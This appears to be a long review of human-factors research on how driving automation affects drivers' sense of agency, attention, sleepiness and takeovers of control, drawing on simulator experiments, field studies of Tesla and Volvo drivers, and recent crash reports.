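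The drivers felt equally in control of their speed with and without the help, giving average ratings above 5 out of 7 in every condition. They also held a steadier speed afterwards and rated their own driving more highly. An earlier study by the same group found that automation considerably reduced the sense of agency, so the match between the car's braking and the driver's intention may explain why it didn't fall here. But the researchers never told the drivers about the assistance. Drivers in real cars usually know that they have it, and they might be less inclined to credit themselves for the driving.

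People can feel more in control when a computer helps them, even if it ignores some of their commands. In Wen, Yamashita and Asama's *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (2015), 17 students used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 ms. In half of the trials, the computer ignored many of the key presses that would have turned the dot away from the square. At the two longer delays, the students got the dot to the square sooner with this help and rated their control higher than without it.

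At 100 ms the help made no difference to the ratings or to the time taken. This suggests that people infer control from success when they can't easily tell which movement followed which command. Steering is probably closer to the 100 ms condition. Changing lanes or settling at a new cruising speed takes the car longer after the driver asks for it, so she might more easily mistake the car's work for her own.

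In *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction* (Endo, Fröhner and colleagues, 2020), 22 participants moved a handle toward one of three targets while a motor pushed it in the correct direction, in the wrong direction or not at all. Participants reported a stronger sense of agency when the motor pushed in the correct direction than when it pushed in the wrong one, even though they supplied slightly less of the force that moved the handle (77 percent compared with 80 percent).

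This is weaker evidence than it sounds. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated their agency at 0.68 with correct guidance, 0.56 with wrong guidance and 0.76 with no guidance. The difference between correct and wrong guidance fell just short of statistical significance. The experiment therefore suggests that people feel more agency with correct guidance than with wrong guidance, but not that they feel more than with no guidance.

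Nakashima and Kumada (2020), in *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation*, tested a situation closer to that of someone who knows the machine is doing most of the work. They asked 27 people to press a key to stop a moving circle and warned them that it would sometimes stop by itself, which it did in three-quarters of the trials. Afterwards, the participants rated from 1 to 100 how much they had stopped the circle themselves.

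When the circle stopped abruptly, people easily distinguished their own stops from automatic ones. When it slowed gradually toward a visible target, they felt more responsible for automatic stops and less responsible for their own than they did with abrupt stops, so the ratings for the two were nearly the same. A car braking smoothly toward a stop line also provides gradual slowing and a visible target, so a driver who touches the brake at about the same moment may have little idea whether she or the car stopped it.

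### Whether binding measures agency at all

Binding is an attractive measure because people cannot easily adjust it to please the experimenter. But many experiments compare trials where people press a key with trials where they only watch, and pressing a key may itself change how people judge time. In *Intentional Binding*, Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility with two experiments of 40 people each.

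The first experiment used the usual design, in which people either pressed a key that turned a symbol yellow or watched a symbol appear and turn yellow on its own. They underestimated the interval before the color change by 149 ms when they acted and by 79 ms when they watched. The 70 ms difference is the ordinary binding effect.

In the second experiment, participants pressed a key in both conditions. In one condition, the symbol was white until the key press turned it yellow. In the other, the symbol was already changing colour at random, so the change after the key press looked as if it would have happened anyway. People felt responsible for the change only in the first condition, but they underestimated the interval by about the same amount in both (131 ms and 143 ms). The data were about seven times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of the size the researchers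 expected from earlier studies. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that people may underestimate the time between any events that seem to belong together, whether or not they feel they caused them.

The objection applies to only part of the autopilot experiment. Participants pressed no button under full automation, so that condition has the flaw that Gutzeit and colleagues describe. They pressed one in the other three conditions, and their estimates still differed between those. However, a person who had just chosen a heading and dialled it in had been busier than one who had only pressed a button. On one theory of time perception, people whose attention is elsewhere register less of the time that passes, which would shorten their estimates even if their sense of agency were unchanged.

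The ratings do not depend on any of this. They fell as automation rose in the autopilot experiment, and they differed between the two conditions in both of Gutzeit and colleagues' experiments. The claim that automation weakens the sense of agency is therefore fairly safe, but it rests mainly on what people say they felt.

### Two forces on one steering wheel

If drivers keep their sense of agency when the car's actions match their intentions, letting them steer together with the car may help. In haptic shared control, the steering wheel pushes on the driver's hands to guide her along the car's planned path, and she can follow the push or resist it.

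Cars on the road differ in whether lane centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane. Among the Level 2 systems that Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) studied in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, it stayed on in those from Ford and Nissan but not in those from Tesla and General Motors.

Under traded control, in which the person and the car take turns driving, someone can become the driver by accident. In the interviews reported in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), one user of a semi-autonomous car said they had to keep some pressure on the wheel so that the car would detect someone there. But if a driver flinched and gripped the wheel, the car would hand over the steering. Another participant's system switched itself off in heavy traffic on a six-lane highway. The study argues that such systems treat control as either on or off, whereas people drive with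 continuous small movements.

At Level 3, the car also decides when the driver should resume driving. *Examining Drivers' Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026), a simulator study with 33 participants, examines how these transitions affect drivers' sense of agency, their trust and how dangerous the situation seems to them. It also examines whether drivers agree with the car's decisions to hand over. Agreement is useful to examine separately because, if drivers keep their sense of agency when the car acts as they intend, a handover that seems sensible should disturb it less than one that seems pointless.

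The motorcyclist experiment by George and colleagues also measured how shared and traded control felt to the drivers. The drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and held a motorized steering wheel. They had no working pedals, because the researchers wanted to isolate the steering. Each person drove once manually and then made the automated drives, which lasted a little under two minutes each. The swerve toward the motorcyclist was a silent failure, meaning that it came without warning.

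In the traded mode, the automation gave way when the driver applied a torque, or turning force, of at least 0.2 newton metres. That is roughly the weight of 100 grams at the rim of an ordinary steering wheel, so a light touch was enough. The automation gradually took over again once the driver's torque had stayed below this threshold for more than a second.

After each automated drive, participants scored seven statements from 1 to 10 on whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions, whether they understood the car, whether the two were working together, and whether they felt responsible, safe and trusting. The researchers had predicted 15 links between these scores and the way people steered, and they confirmed one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood their intentions (slope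 −0.34, p = 0.001). This link remains statistically significant after correcting for 15 tests.

The car was only following its prerecorded path, so it had not understood anybody. George and colleagues conclude that designers could make drivers feel understood just by tuning the forces on the wheel. This could make a good system more pleasant to use, but it could also mislead drivers into expecting the car to avoid a motorcyclist that it has not detected.

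Participants also gave shared control higher scores for having enough control, understanding the car and working with it. George and colleagues had not predicted these differences and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so they treat the differences as leads for later work. Responsibility scores were fairly high in both modes and did not differ reliably. People seem able to feel less in control without feeling less responsible, at least when an experimenter has just told them that they must intervene.

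Drivers' written comments suggest that how responsible they felt depended on the driving situation as well as the driving mode. Some felt less responsible on a straight or quiet road. One felt less responsible when the car could have finished the manoeuvre without help, or when shared control seemed to force a movement. Others felt more responsible because they did not trust the system.

Drivers who reacted later tended to report more control, and it is still unclear why. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, and that a big correction feels more like being in charge, but they did not test this idea. Complacency may seem a likely cause, since people who feel in control may relax, but it does not fit the finding that drivers under shared control both reacted faster and felt more in control.

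The drivers were few and young, and many had little experience with automated cars. They were in no physical danger, and the researchers deliberately kept both modes simple, without warning sounds or takeover requests. George and colleagues present the results as a trial of their method and do not generalise them to other drivers.

### What Tesla drivers say about control

Interviews with owners lack the controls of a laboratory, but they describe real driving. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) reanalysed interviews with 99 people testing Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, a Level 2 system. They searched the transcripts for passages in which someone described accelerating, braking, changing lanes or keeping in lane and mentioned safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted, a simplified version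 of the tracking condition for meaningful human control.

In all 37 passages where drivers felt unsafe, the car had not done what they wanted. This is nearly true by definition, because someone who complains of dangerous braking is saying that the car should have braked differently. The 54 passages where drivers felt safe are more informative. In 13 of them, the car had also failed to do what the driver wanted.

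Some of these drivers felt safe because they could easily overrule the car. One kept a foot near the accelerator almost all the time "so that if it brakes suddenly, I can quickly override it". Another braked whenever the car approached a stop sign too fast, and said using the system had never felt unsafe. These drivers seem to feel in control because they are ready to act, even while the car does most of the driving.

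Other drivers, by contrast, felt safe because when the car surprised them, they concluded that its decision was better than theirs. One thought the car handled motorway bends better than they could. Another was impressed that it kept choosing lanes that did not look faster but turned out to be. Both groups called the system safe, but drivers who defer to the car have less reason to check its next decision than drivers who already have a foot over the pedal.

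The interviews covered general experience, how the car operated, safety, trust and typical use, but had no section on responsibility, so they provide little evidence of whether drivers felt responsible for the car's mistakes. The participants, recruited through social media, were also enthusiastic enough to test unfinished software. The keyword search would have missed anyone who described the same experiences in other words. Suryana and colleagues add that feeling safe is a poor guide to crash risk, and they recommend comparing such interviews with data recorded by the car.

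### Cause or companion of disengagement

Automation weakens drivers' sense of agency and tends to make them stop watching the road. Wen, Kuroki and Asama's proposal to preserve the sense of agency assumes that losing it contributes to this inattention. But having nothing to do could cause both effects separately. Inattention could also weaken the sense of agency, since a driver who was looking at her phone while the car changed lanes is unlikely to feel that she changed lanes.

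Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, tested whether automation affects behaviour by changing the sense of agency, using tasks other than driving. In one experiment, 43 students earned money as a balloon on a screen inflated, and lost that balloon's earnings if it burst before they stopped it. The level of automation determined how much say they had in starting the inflation, but they always decided when to stop. With more automation, they felt less in control and took fewer risks. In the statistical analysis, the reduced feeling of control accounted for the whole effect on risk-taking.

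That analysis cannot show that a weaker sense of agency made people more cautious, because Chen and Zhang measured the sense of agency without changing it independently of the automation. Whatever lowered the ratings might also have made people cautious for another reason. The link between a weaker sense of agency and more caution counts only a little against the worry that drivers who feel less agency will pay less attention, because taking a chance on a balloon differs from failing to watch a road.

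A driving experiment by Fu and colleagues, which Wen and colleagues describe in their braking study, is similarly ambiguous. An emergency braking system that missed half of the potential collisions kept drivers more engaged than one that detected them all, and the drivers with the worse system completed the course without a crash. They may have felt more in control, or learned that they could not rely on the system. Wen and colleagues do not recommend making cars worse to keep people alert, because doing so could reduce safety and add to the driver's workload.

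So far, there is much better evidence that a weaker sense of agency accompanies disengagement than that it causes it. A direct test would leave the car's share of the work unchanged, strengthen the driver's sense of agency, and measure whether she watched the road more closely. Nakashima and Kumada used gradual stops to alter the sense of agency in this way, but they did not measure attention. Strengthening it could also reduce attention, because a driver who wrongly feels that she is doing the braking may see no need to check whether the car will brake next time.

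## Why drivers stop watching the road

Most explanations of driver disengagement start with the job that automation leaves to the driver, though a weaker sense of agency may also contribute. When the car steers, the driver's hands have nothing to do, and she loses some of the information she got through the wheel. Her workload falls, and events that require her to act become rare. After a while she grows less alert, or sleepy. Every uneventful trip also gives her another reason to trust the car, and eventually she fills the time with something else.

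The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others, and they can happen in a different order. A driver can pick up her phone on her first day with the car because a message has arrived, before she becomes tired or complacent.

### What steering does for attention

Manual driving forces people to look at the road. A driver looks just ahead to stay in her lane and further away to prepare for the next bend, and she sees and feels the result each time she moves the wheel. If she looks at her phone for too long, the car drifts. Lane centring stops the drift, so she no longer needs to look up to stay in her lane, and she loses an early sign that she has looked away for too long.

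Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023), in *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, argue that having to steer promotes attention, partly because people look for information relevant to the actions they can take. In the research they reviewed for the UK's transport department, drivers looked less at the centre of the road as they gave up more physical control. Attention fell even in studies that gave drivers nothing else to do.

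Older evidence on the loss of feedback comes from research on aircraft control. Around 1980, Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel found that people who had handed control to an automatic system were slower to notice changes in how the controls behaved, and recovered less well, than people who had kept control. A driver whose car is steering itself on a wet road may likewise miss a change in grip that she would have felt through the wheel if she had been steering.

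If steering keeps people attentive, systems that share the steering with the driver should do better than hands-free ones. A survey of owners by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, is consistent with this. Carsten and colleagues report in their review that 38 percent of people with Nissan's ProPilot Assist, which shares the steering, said they had never received a warning for inattention, compared with 16 percent for Tesla's Autopilot and 10 percent for General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise. But they acknowledge that different kinds of people may buy these cars. The systems also monitor different things, so a driver who stares at her phone with one hand on the wheel can get no warning from a system that checks only her hands.

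### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay mainly about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate. The person supervising must check that the automation is working and take over when it isn't.

Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to both monitoring an automated system and taking over from it. Research on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and the person has to do it when something has already gone wrong and the work is harder than usual. If designers gave a decision to the computer because it decides better or faster, a person also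 cannot easily check that decision while the process is running.

The last irony in Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation" is that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training, because operators who rarely have to step in get the least practice. In 2017 Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, made the more general claim that as automation becomes more reliable, the people supervising it become less likely to know what is going on and less able to take over. She called this the automation conundrum.

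Better automation can make supervised driving safer or more dangerous, because safety depends on both how many errors the system makes and what share of them the driver misses. Endsley's claim is about the share missed. Suppose a system makes ten serious errors in 10,000 miles and its driver misses 5 percent of them, so that on average she misses 0.5 errors. A later version makes only one error over the same distance, but she now misses 40 percent of such errors, or 0.4 on average, which is a slight improvement. If she missed more than half of them, the more reliable car would be more dangerous.

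### Underload, fatigue and trust

Having little to do can make people tired, even if they slept well. Psychologists call this passive fatigue, to distinguish it from the tiredness caused by hard driving. *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, an experiment comparing hour-long automated and manual drives, started from the hypothesis that passive fatigue sets in after about 40 minutes of low workload. Bainbridge's half-hour limit for effective watching is similar. Both ideas apply to a long motorway journey, but neither explains why someone looks away five minutes after joining the road.

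Trust is a better explanation for that. Complacency, in the technical sense, means relying on a system because one trusts it too much, and drivers get few chances to correct this error in ordinary driving. Suppose one system makes a dangerous mistake every 5,000 miles on average and another every 50,000. Over 500 miles, a driver has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no such mistake from the first system and a 99 percent chance with the second. She can therefore learn very little about which system she has from 500 miles without a mistake, though the experience may feel like a thorough test.

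Some of the extra distraction may be deliberate. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) reports that drivers believe activities such as using a phone are safer with partial automation than without it. They may be right about a single brief glance, because the car will hold its lane. But a driver who thinks this way may look away for longer and more often, and the car can still meet something it does not recognise.

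Experience with automation and experience of driving seem to have opposite effects on how much drivers do besides driving. Carsten and colleagues describe studies in which people used to driver assistance did more unrelated activities while it was on. In another study, novice drivers did more of these activities than experienced drivers. The novices had held a licence for less than three years and driven less than 10,000 km in the past year, so they may have known less about what can go wrong.

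### In, on and out of the loop

Researchers often say that a disengaged driver is "out of the loop", but they long used the phrase for different things. Some meant that the driver had given up the steering wheel and pedals, and others that she had stopped paying attention. A group of specialists from Europe, North America and Japan proposed definitions that separate physical control from monitoring:

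- A driver is **in the loop** if she physically controls the car and monitors the driving situation.
- She is **on the loop** if the car has physical control and she monitors the situation.
- She is **out of the loop** if she is not monitoring the situation, whether or not she is steering.

By this definition, someone who steers an ordinary car while reading a message is also out of the loop. In writing about automation, though, the phrase usually refers to someone who is neither steering nor following what is happening. The group also treats the three states as regions on a continuous scale, so a driver who feels the wheel push against her hands under shared control is partly in the loop.

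Monitoring means watching the road and understanding what is happening, including what the automation is doing, well enough to anticipate what will happen next. At Level 2, the driver's job is to stay "on the loop" by monitoring in this way. Level 3 automation is designed to let the driver be "out of the loop", for example while reading a book.

Nobody can observe monitoring directly, so researchers rely on several substitutes. The most common is to film drivers' eyes and record where they look and for how long. Many studies count glances away from the road that last more than two seconds, the time a car at 65 mph takes to travel 58 metres. This threshold comes from a study that recorded 100 cars in everyday use and found that single glances longer than two seconds significantly increased the risk of a crash. US guidelines for in-car devices adopted it, along with a 12-second limit on the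 total glance time for a task.

However, counting only long glances understates the danger. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes a later and larger set of recordings in which shorter glances led to most of the rear-end crashes. A short glance can lead to a crash if the car in front brakes at that moment, and drivers take far more short glances than long ones.

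Eye recordings also miss drivers who look at the road while thinking about something else. According to Carsten and colleagues, people who are daydreaming or doing a demanding mental task tend to stare straight ahead and check the edges of the scene less often. A simple measure of time spent looking at the road would give these drivers a good score.

Another method is to stage a hazard, such as a car pulling out from a side road, and record whether the driver notices it and how soon she reacts. This tests what matters most for safety, but a slow reaction does not prove that she was out of the loop beforehand. Her foot may have been far from the brake, for example.

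In a simulator, researchers can also freeze the scene, blank the screens and ask the driver what cars were around her, how quickly they were approaching and what was about to happen. Her answers show her situation awareness, which Endsley defined as perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means and predicting what it will do next. These questions come closest to the definition of monitoring, but researchers can't pause traffic on a public road to ask them. The studies of real traffic below rely instead on where drivers looked and what they did with their hands.

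### Drivers on real roads

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied where Tesla drivers looked before and after they switched Autopilot off. They drew on about 500,000 miles of Autopilot driving and modelled glances from 290 of these driver-initiated switch-offs, according to InsideEVs. Drivers looked away from the road for longer when Autopilot was on. The difference was largest for glances down and toward the central dashboard screen.

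*How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) reports that the average glance was 0.3 seconds longer with Autopilot than in manual driving, and the proportion of glances lasting more than two seconds was 425 percent higher. The second figure is a relative increase in a proportion that may have been small. If 2 percent of glances lasted that long in manual driving, the proportion with Autopilot would be 10.5 percent. The glances also come from around the time when drivers had decided to take over, so they may not be typical of the long stretches in between.

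A Virginia study of Level 2 cars in everyday use also found that drivers spent less time with their eyes on driving when the automation was on, and Gaspar and Carney found that individual glances away from the road were longer. This research does not establish whether drivers start looking away on the first day or learn to do so over several weeks.

IIHS and MIT lent cars to volunteers for a month. The larger of two studies, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), followed 29 people from the Boston area who drove Volvo S90s with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. Cameras recorded whether they were using a phone, operating the car's screen or buttons, eating, drinking, grooming, reaching for something or reading. The analysis covered driving at more than 25 mph on motorways and similar roads.

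Volvo updated the cars' software twice during the three years of the project, so the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups. Group A drove before the updates, group B between them and group C after both. The table shows the percentage of time that drivers spent on any of the distracting activities.

| Group | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
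|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 | 7.9 |

Over the first two weeks, groups A and B were distracted about half as often with Pilot Assist as in manual driving, although IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reported that all three groups were distracted more often with it than without it. In the second half of the month, groups A and B were distracted with Pilot Assist more than three times as often as before. These drivers seem to have started out cautious and become complacent.

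The last column is a reason to be careful. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in total in the last two weeks, so the 24.7 percent represents about nine minutes of distraction. Nearly all of it was eating, drinking, grooming and similar activities, while their use of phones and screens fell. One or two meals could account for much of the change. Across all three groups, Pilot Assist significantly raised the odds of distraction in two of the six comparisons with manual driving, for group B in the second half of the month and for group C in the first. Some narrower measures also rose. In the last two weeks, for example, group A's drivers had both hands off the wheel for 6.2 percent of the time with Pilot Assist, compared with 0.6 percent in manual driving.

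Group C provided much more data and showed a different pattern. These drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start, so there was little sign of gradual learning. The researchers had recruited them for the amount of motorway driving they did, and had emphasised the benefits of the automation in their training, whereas the training for groups A and B emphasised its limits. Either difference, or the improved software, might explain the early distraction. Reagan and colleagues cannot separate these causes, but the training is worth testing because it would be cheap to change.

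Fatigue probably explains little of the distraction in these cars. The average trip contributed only 13 minutes of motorway driving to the analysis, well short of the half-hour or more that fatigue takes to set in, according to theories of vigilance and passive fatigue. The drivers had time to get bored, but watching probably didn't wear most of them out.

The other study followed 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, and together they covered a little more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car reminded them to pay attention 3,858 times, about once every three miles. The number of reminders is a poor measure of how often drivers stopped paying attention, because Autopilot at the time monitored attention only through the force on the steering wheel, and about half of the reminders came when the driver had at least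 one hand on the wheel.

Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders became 26 percent more frequent per mile, while the number that escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64 percent. Drivers had learned to respond quickly, usually by nudging the wheel. They also spent more of the time around each reminder looking away from the road, doing something else or driving with both hands off the wheel. The longer they had used the system, the sooner they took their hands off again after the reminder stopped.

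Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could ignore the road before the car issued a reminder. The video analysis covered only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one, so it does not show how attentive drivers were during the rest of the drive. Individual habits also mattered a great deal, since one person accounted for 12 of the 16 times that a driver ignored every warning until the car locked them out of Autopilot.

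Most of this research comes from the United States. Carsten and colleagues doubt that the results would apply fully to British drivers, who they say are much less likely to do other things at the wheel.

### Studies that found no decline

Some drivers insist that they pay more attention when Autopilot is on, and experiments at the University of Utah partly support them. *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving* compared the two kinds of driving on real roads, among younger and late-middle-aged people who were new to partial automation. Using measures that included variation in heart rate, the researchers found very strong evidence that arousal and mental demand were the same in both.

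In a study around Salt Lake City, drivers new to Level 2 automation drove cars from Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo and Nissan on a straight, busy motorway and a winding mountain one. *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior under partial vehicle automation* reports that in the first session, these drivers paid more attention to their surroundings with the automation on than when driving manually.

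These findings count against the idea that automation makes drivers less alert as soon as they switch it on. Supervising an unfamiliar machine may be as much work as driving. But the findings conflict less with the field studies than they seem to, because the Utah drivers were new to the automation, and Volvo's groups A and B were also less distracted with Pilot Assist at first. Driving a set route in an experiment is also different from commuting in a borrowed car after being told to treat it as one's own.

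Arousal does not guarantee attention to the road. A driver answering a message is wide awake and may be thinking hard. Equal arousal in manual and automated driving would count against underload and passive fatigue as causes of disengagement, at least for beginners on short drives. Drivers could still disengage because they trust the automation, or because they have a free hand and a phone within reach.

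The evidence therefore best supports only part of the full chain. When the car steers, many drivers do more unrelated things and look away from the road for longer, and some do this more over a few weeks as they learn what they can do without consequences. The field studies give much less support to the claim that ordinary drivers disengage because monitoring has exhausted them.

### Drivers who fall asleep

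Sleep is the most complete form of disengagement, and the evidence about it is mostly anecdotal. NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seats of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, cited the count in September when he asked the US government to act, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). NBC also found 13 cases in which drivers were fined for using the cars' automated driving system dangerously, according to Darth Sahara's *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026).

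Some drivers who appear to be asleep in videos may be awake or pretending, but that cannot account for every case. InsideEVs describes a woman whose video convinced viewers that she was asleep while her Tesla drove. She replied that her eyes were open. CBS News' *Disturbing video shows driver apparently asleep in moving Tesla on highway* reports that when an earlier video circulated of a driver with his head between his legs, a Tesla spokesperson said such clips "appear to be dangerous pranks or hoaxes". SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* reports that in November 2026, police in Ottawa stopped and charged a Model Y driver whom an officer had seen with closed eyes and no hands on the wheel.

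The videos show that some people probably sleep in moving Teslas, but not how many. People film and post what is striking, and Full Self-Driving has well over a million users. The increase in videos in 2026 could come from more sleeping, more users or more people looking out for sleeping drivers.

It is also unclear how often automation causes drivers to fall asleep. Tired people fall asleep in ordinary cars too, but they soon leave the lane and either wake up or crash. A car that steers itself can keep going, which gives others time to film the driver. Automation could lead to more videos of sleeping drivers even if it made nobody sleepier. It could also save the life of someone who would have dozed off anyway, or encourage someone to set out when too tired to drive.

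The most serious recent case happened in Fairfield, California, shortly before midnight on October 13, 2026. Highway patrol officers had closed part of Interstate 80 while they dealt with an earlier fatal crash, and marked the closure with cones, flares and flashing lights. A Tesla drove into the closed section and hit a parked patrol car from behind. Two officers inside were seriously injured and later left hospital. The collision itself is well established, because the patrol has released dashcam footage of it.

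The rest of the account depends mainly on the driver, a 22-year-old man who reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026) reports that investigators had not independently confirmed that the system was active at the moment of impact, and that the patrol had not released the car's model or software version. The car's data could show what the system was doing. Sukheja's initial coverage, *California man crashes into police car after falling asleep in his self-driving*, reported that the investigation was continuing and that the authorities had announced no charges.

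A crash in Texas in June shows why the data matter, since a driver who was asleep or unconscious is unlikely to know what the car was doing. Local authorities first said that a Tesla's driver assistance was on when the car hit a house and killed a woman inside. The driver said he had switched on Full Self-Driving and then "passed out". According to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026), the NTSB's preliminary findings were that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the system, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed.

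If the Fairfield driver's account is correct, the software drove into a marked closure, and the car did not wake the driver or stop in time. If the system was off, the crash was an ordinary case of falling asleep at the wheel and had little to do with automation.

### Supervising other AI systems

Endsley extended the argument from machines such as aircraft to AI in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Endsley argues that Bainbridge's warnings still apply because people must still oversee systems that work well most of the time but sometimes fail. AI makes this oversight harder because, as a system becomes more capable and adaptive, people find it harder to understand it, know its limits and judge when to step in.

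On this view, growing trust and the loss of practice are problems for anyone who supervises an AI system, whether or not it moves. Bainbridge's limit on vigilance also applies to these supervisors, because it concerns how long people have been watching, not how quickly they must then respond. But the need to steer in order to keep watching the road is specific to vehicles and other machines that people control by hand.

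Being out of the loop is a much worse problem when someone has to take over quickly. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Without time to check and think, a person must act on very little information. A supervisor who can stop the process and study it can recover, but a driver approaching a closed motorway lane may have only a few seconds.

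## How a driver takes back control when the car asks

At Level 3, a takeover request gives the person in the driver's seat a limited time to stop reading or watching a film and start driving. Level 2 cars also issue requests, for instance when they can no longer detect the lane markings.

In experiments, drivers turn the wheel or press a pedal an average of about three seconds after the car asks them to take over. They often need longer to understand the traffic around them, and longer still to drive as steadily as usual.

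### From the request to steady driving

Imagine a Level 3 car travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway while the person in the driver's seat reads on her phone. Roadworks have closed her lane ahead. Getting past them safely takes eight steps, and each can go wrong:

1. The car detects that it cannot continue. If it detects the closure late, she has less time for everything else. If it misses the closure, it issues no request at all.
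2. The car issues the request, usually as a sound and a message on a screen. She may not notice a silent message while she is reading, or she may take a very early request for a false alarm.
3. She looks up, but perhaps at the dashboard to find out what the car wants, and not at the road.
4. She frees her hands, takes hold of the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals. She may fumble with the phone or drop it.
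5. She works out the scene: which lane is closed, how quickly she is approaching it and who is beside her. She can easily overlook a car in her blind spot.
6. She chooses between braking and changing lanes, and may pick the wrong one.
7. She acts. After a period without driving, she may turn the wheel too far or brake so hard that the car behind cannot stop.
8. She settles back into driving. For a while she may drift within the lane or misjudge her speed.

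The steps in taking back control overlap, and drivers can be physically ready before they understand the situation. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020) cites an experiment by Zeeb and colleagues in which drivers could grab the wheel quickly while still poorly aware of the traffic.

### Measuring a takeover

Takeover time ends at the start of step 7, with the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10 percent, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles. Some experiments count a different action. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), drivers took over by pressing a red button on the steering wheel, which they could do before deciding how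 to steer. A difference of a few tenths of a second between two studies may therefore come from how they define takeover time.

The time budget is how long the car would take to reach the hazard, or the limit of its automation, if it kept its speed after the request. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 36 metres a second, so a 10-second budget is about 361 metres. If the driver takes 2.7 seconds to begin braking, the car travels 98 metres in that time and has 263 left. Firm braking at 4 metres per second squared would stop it in 163 metres, about 100 metres before the hazard or limit.

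With a 7-second budget, she starts 253 metres away. After the same 2.7-second reaction, she has 155 metres left, about 8 metres too few to stop at that rate, so she must brake harder or change lanes.

Neither figure shows how well she drove. For that, researchers use measures of takeover quality, including:

- **Minimum time to collision.** Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car 72 metres from a stationary lorry at 130 km/h is 2 seconds from hitting it. The minimum is the closest the driver came to a collision by this measure.
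- **Peak acceleration.** Researchers record the hardest braking, the strongest sideways force or the sharpest increase in speed. High values suggest a late or panicked response.
- **Lane deviation.** This is how far the car strays from its proper path, or how much its position in the lane varies.

These measures can disagree. A driver who brakes as hard as possible may keep a long minimum time to collision, but she frightens her passengers and endangers the car behind. Liang and colleagues found no agreed standard for a good takeover in their review and recommend combining measurements of the car's movement with how the driver experienced the takeover.

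A fast first input can be a sign of a bad takeover. A driver who swerves 1.5 seconds after the request without checking her mirrors has a shorter takeover time than one who checks them and brakes gently after 3 seconds, but she could hit a motorcycle in the next lane.

### How long drivers take

In 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues tested distracted drivers in a simulator at 120 km/h, giving them either 5 or 7 seconds' warning to take over. Drivers given 5 seconds took over in 2.10 seconds on average. Those given 7 seconds took 2.89 seconds, but still had 1.21 seconds more to finish the manoeuvre. Gold and colleagues recommended at least 7 seconds' warning, although they found that drivers' awareness of the situation was still low with that much time.

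Seven seconds became a common time budget in later experiments, but the case for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Liang and colleagues list eleven studies that recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. A study that compares only 4 and 7 seconds can't establish that 7 is enough, even if drivers do better with it.

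*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports that drivers in an experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. A few people took much longer than the rest, so Eriksson and Stanton argued for reporting the whole range of times as well as the average. The longest times do not prove that anyone needed 25 seconds, since a driver with no reason to hurry may finish what she is reading first.

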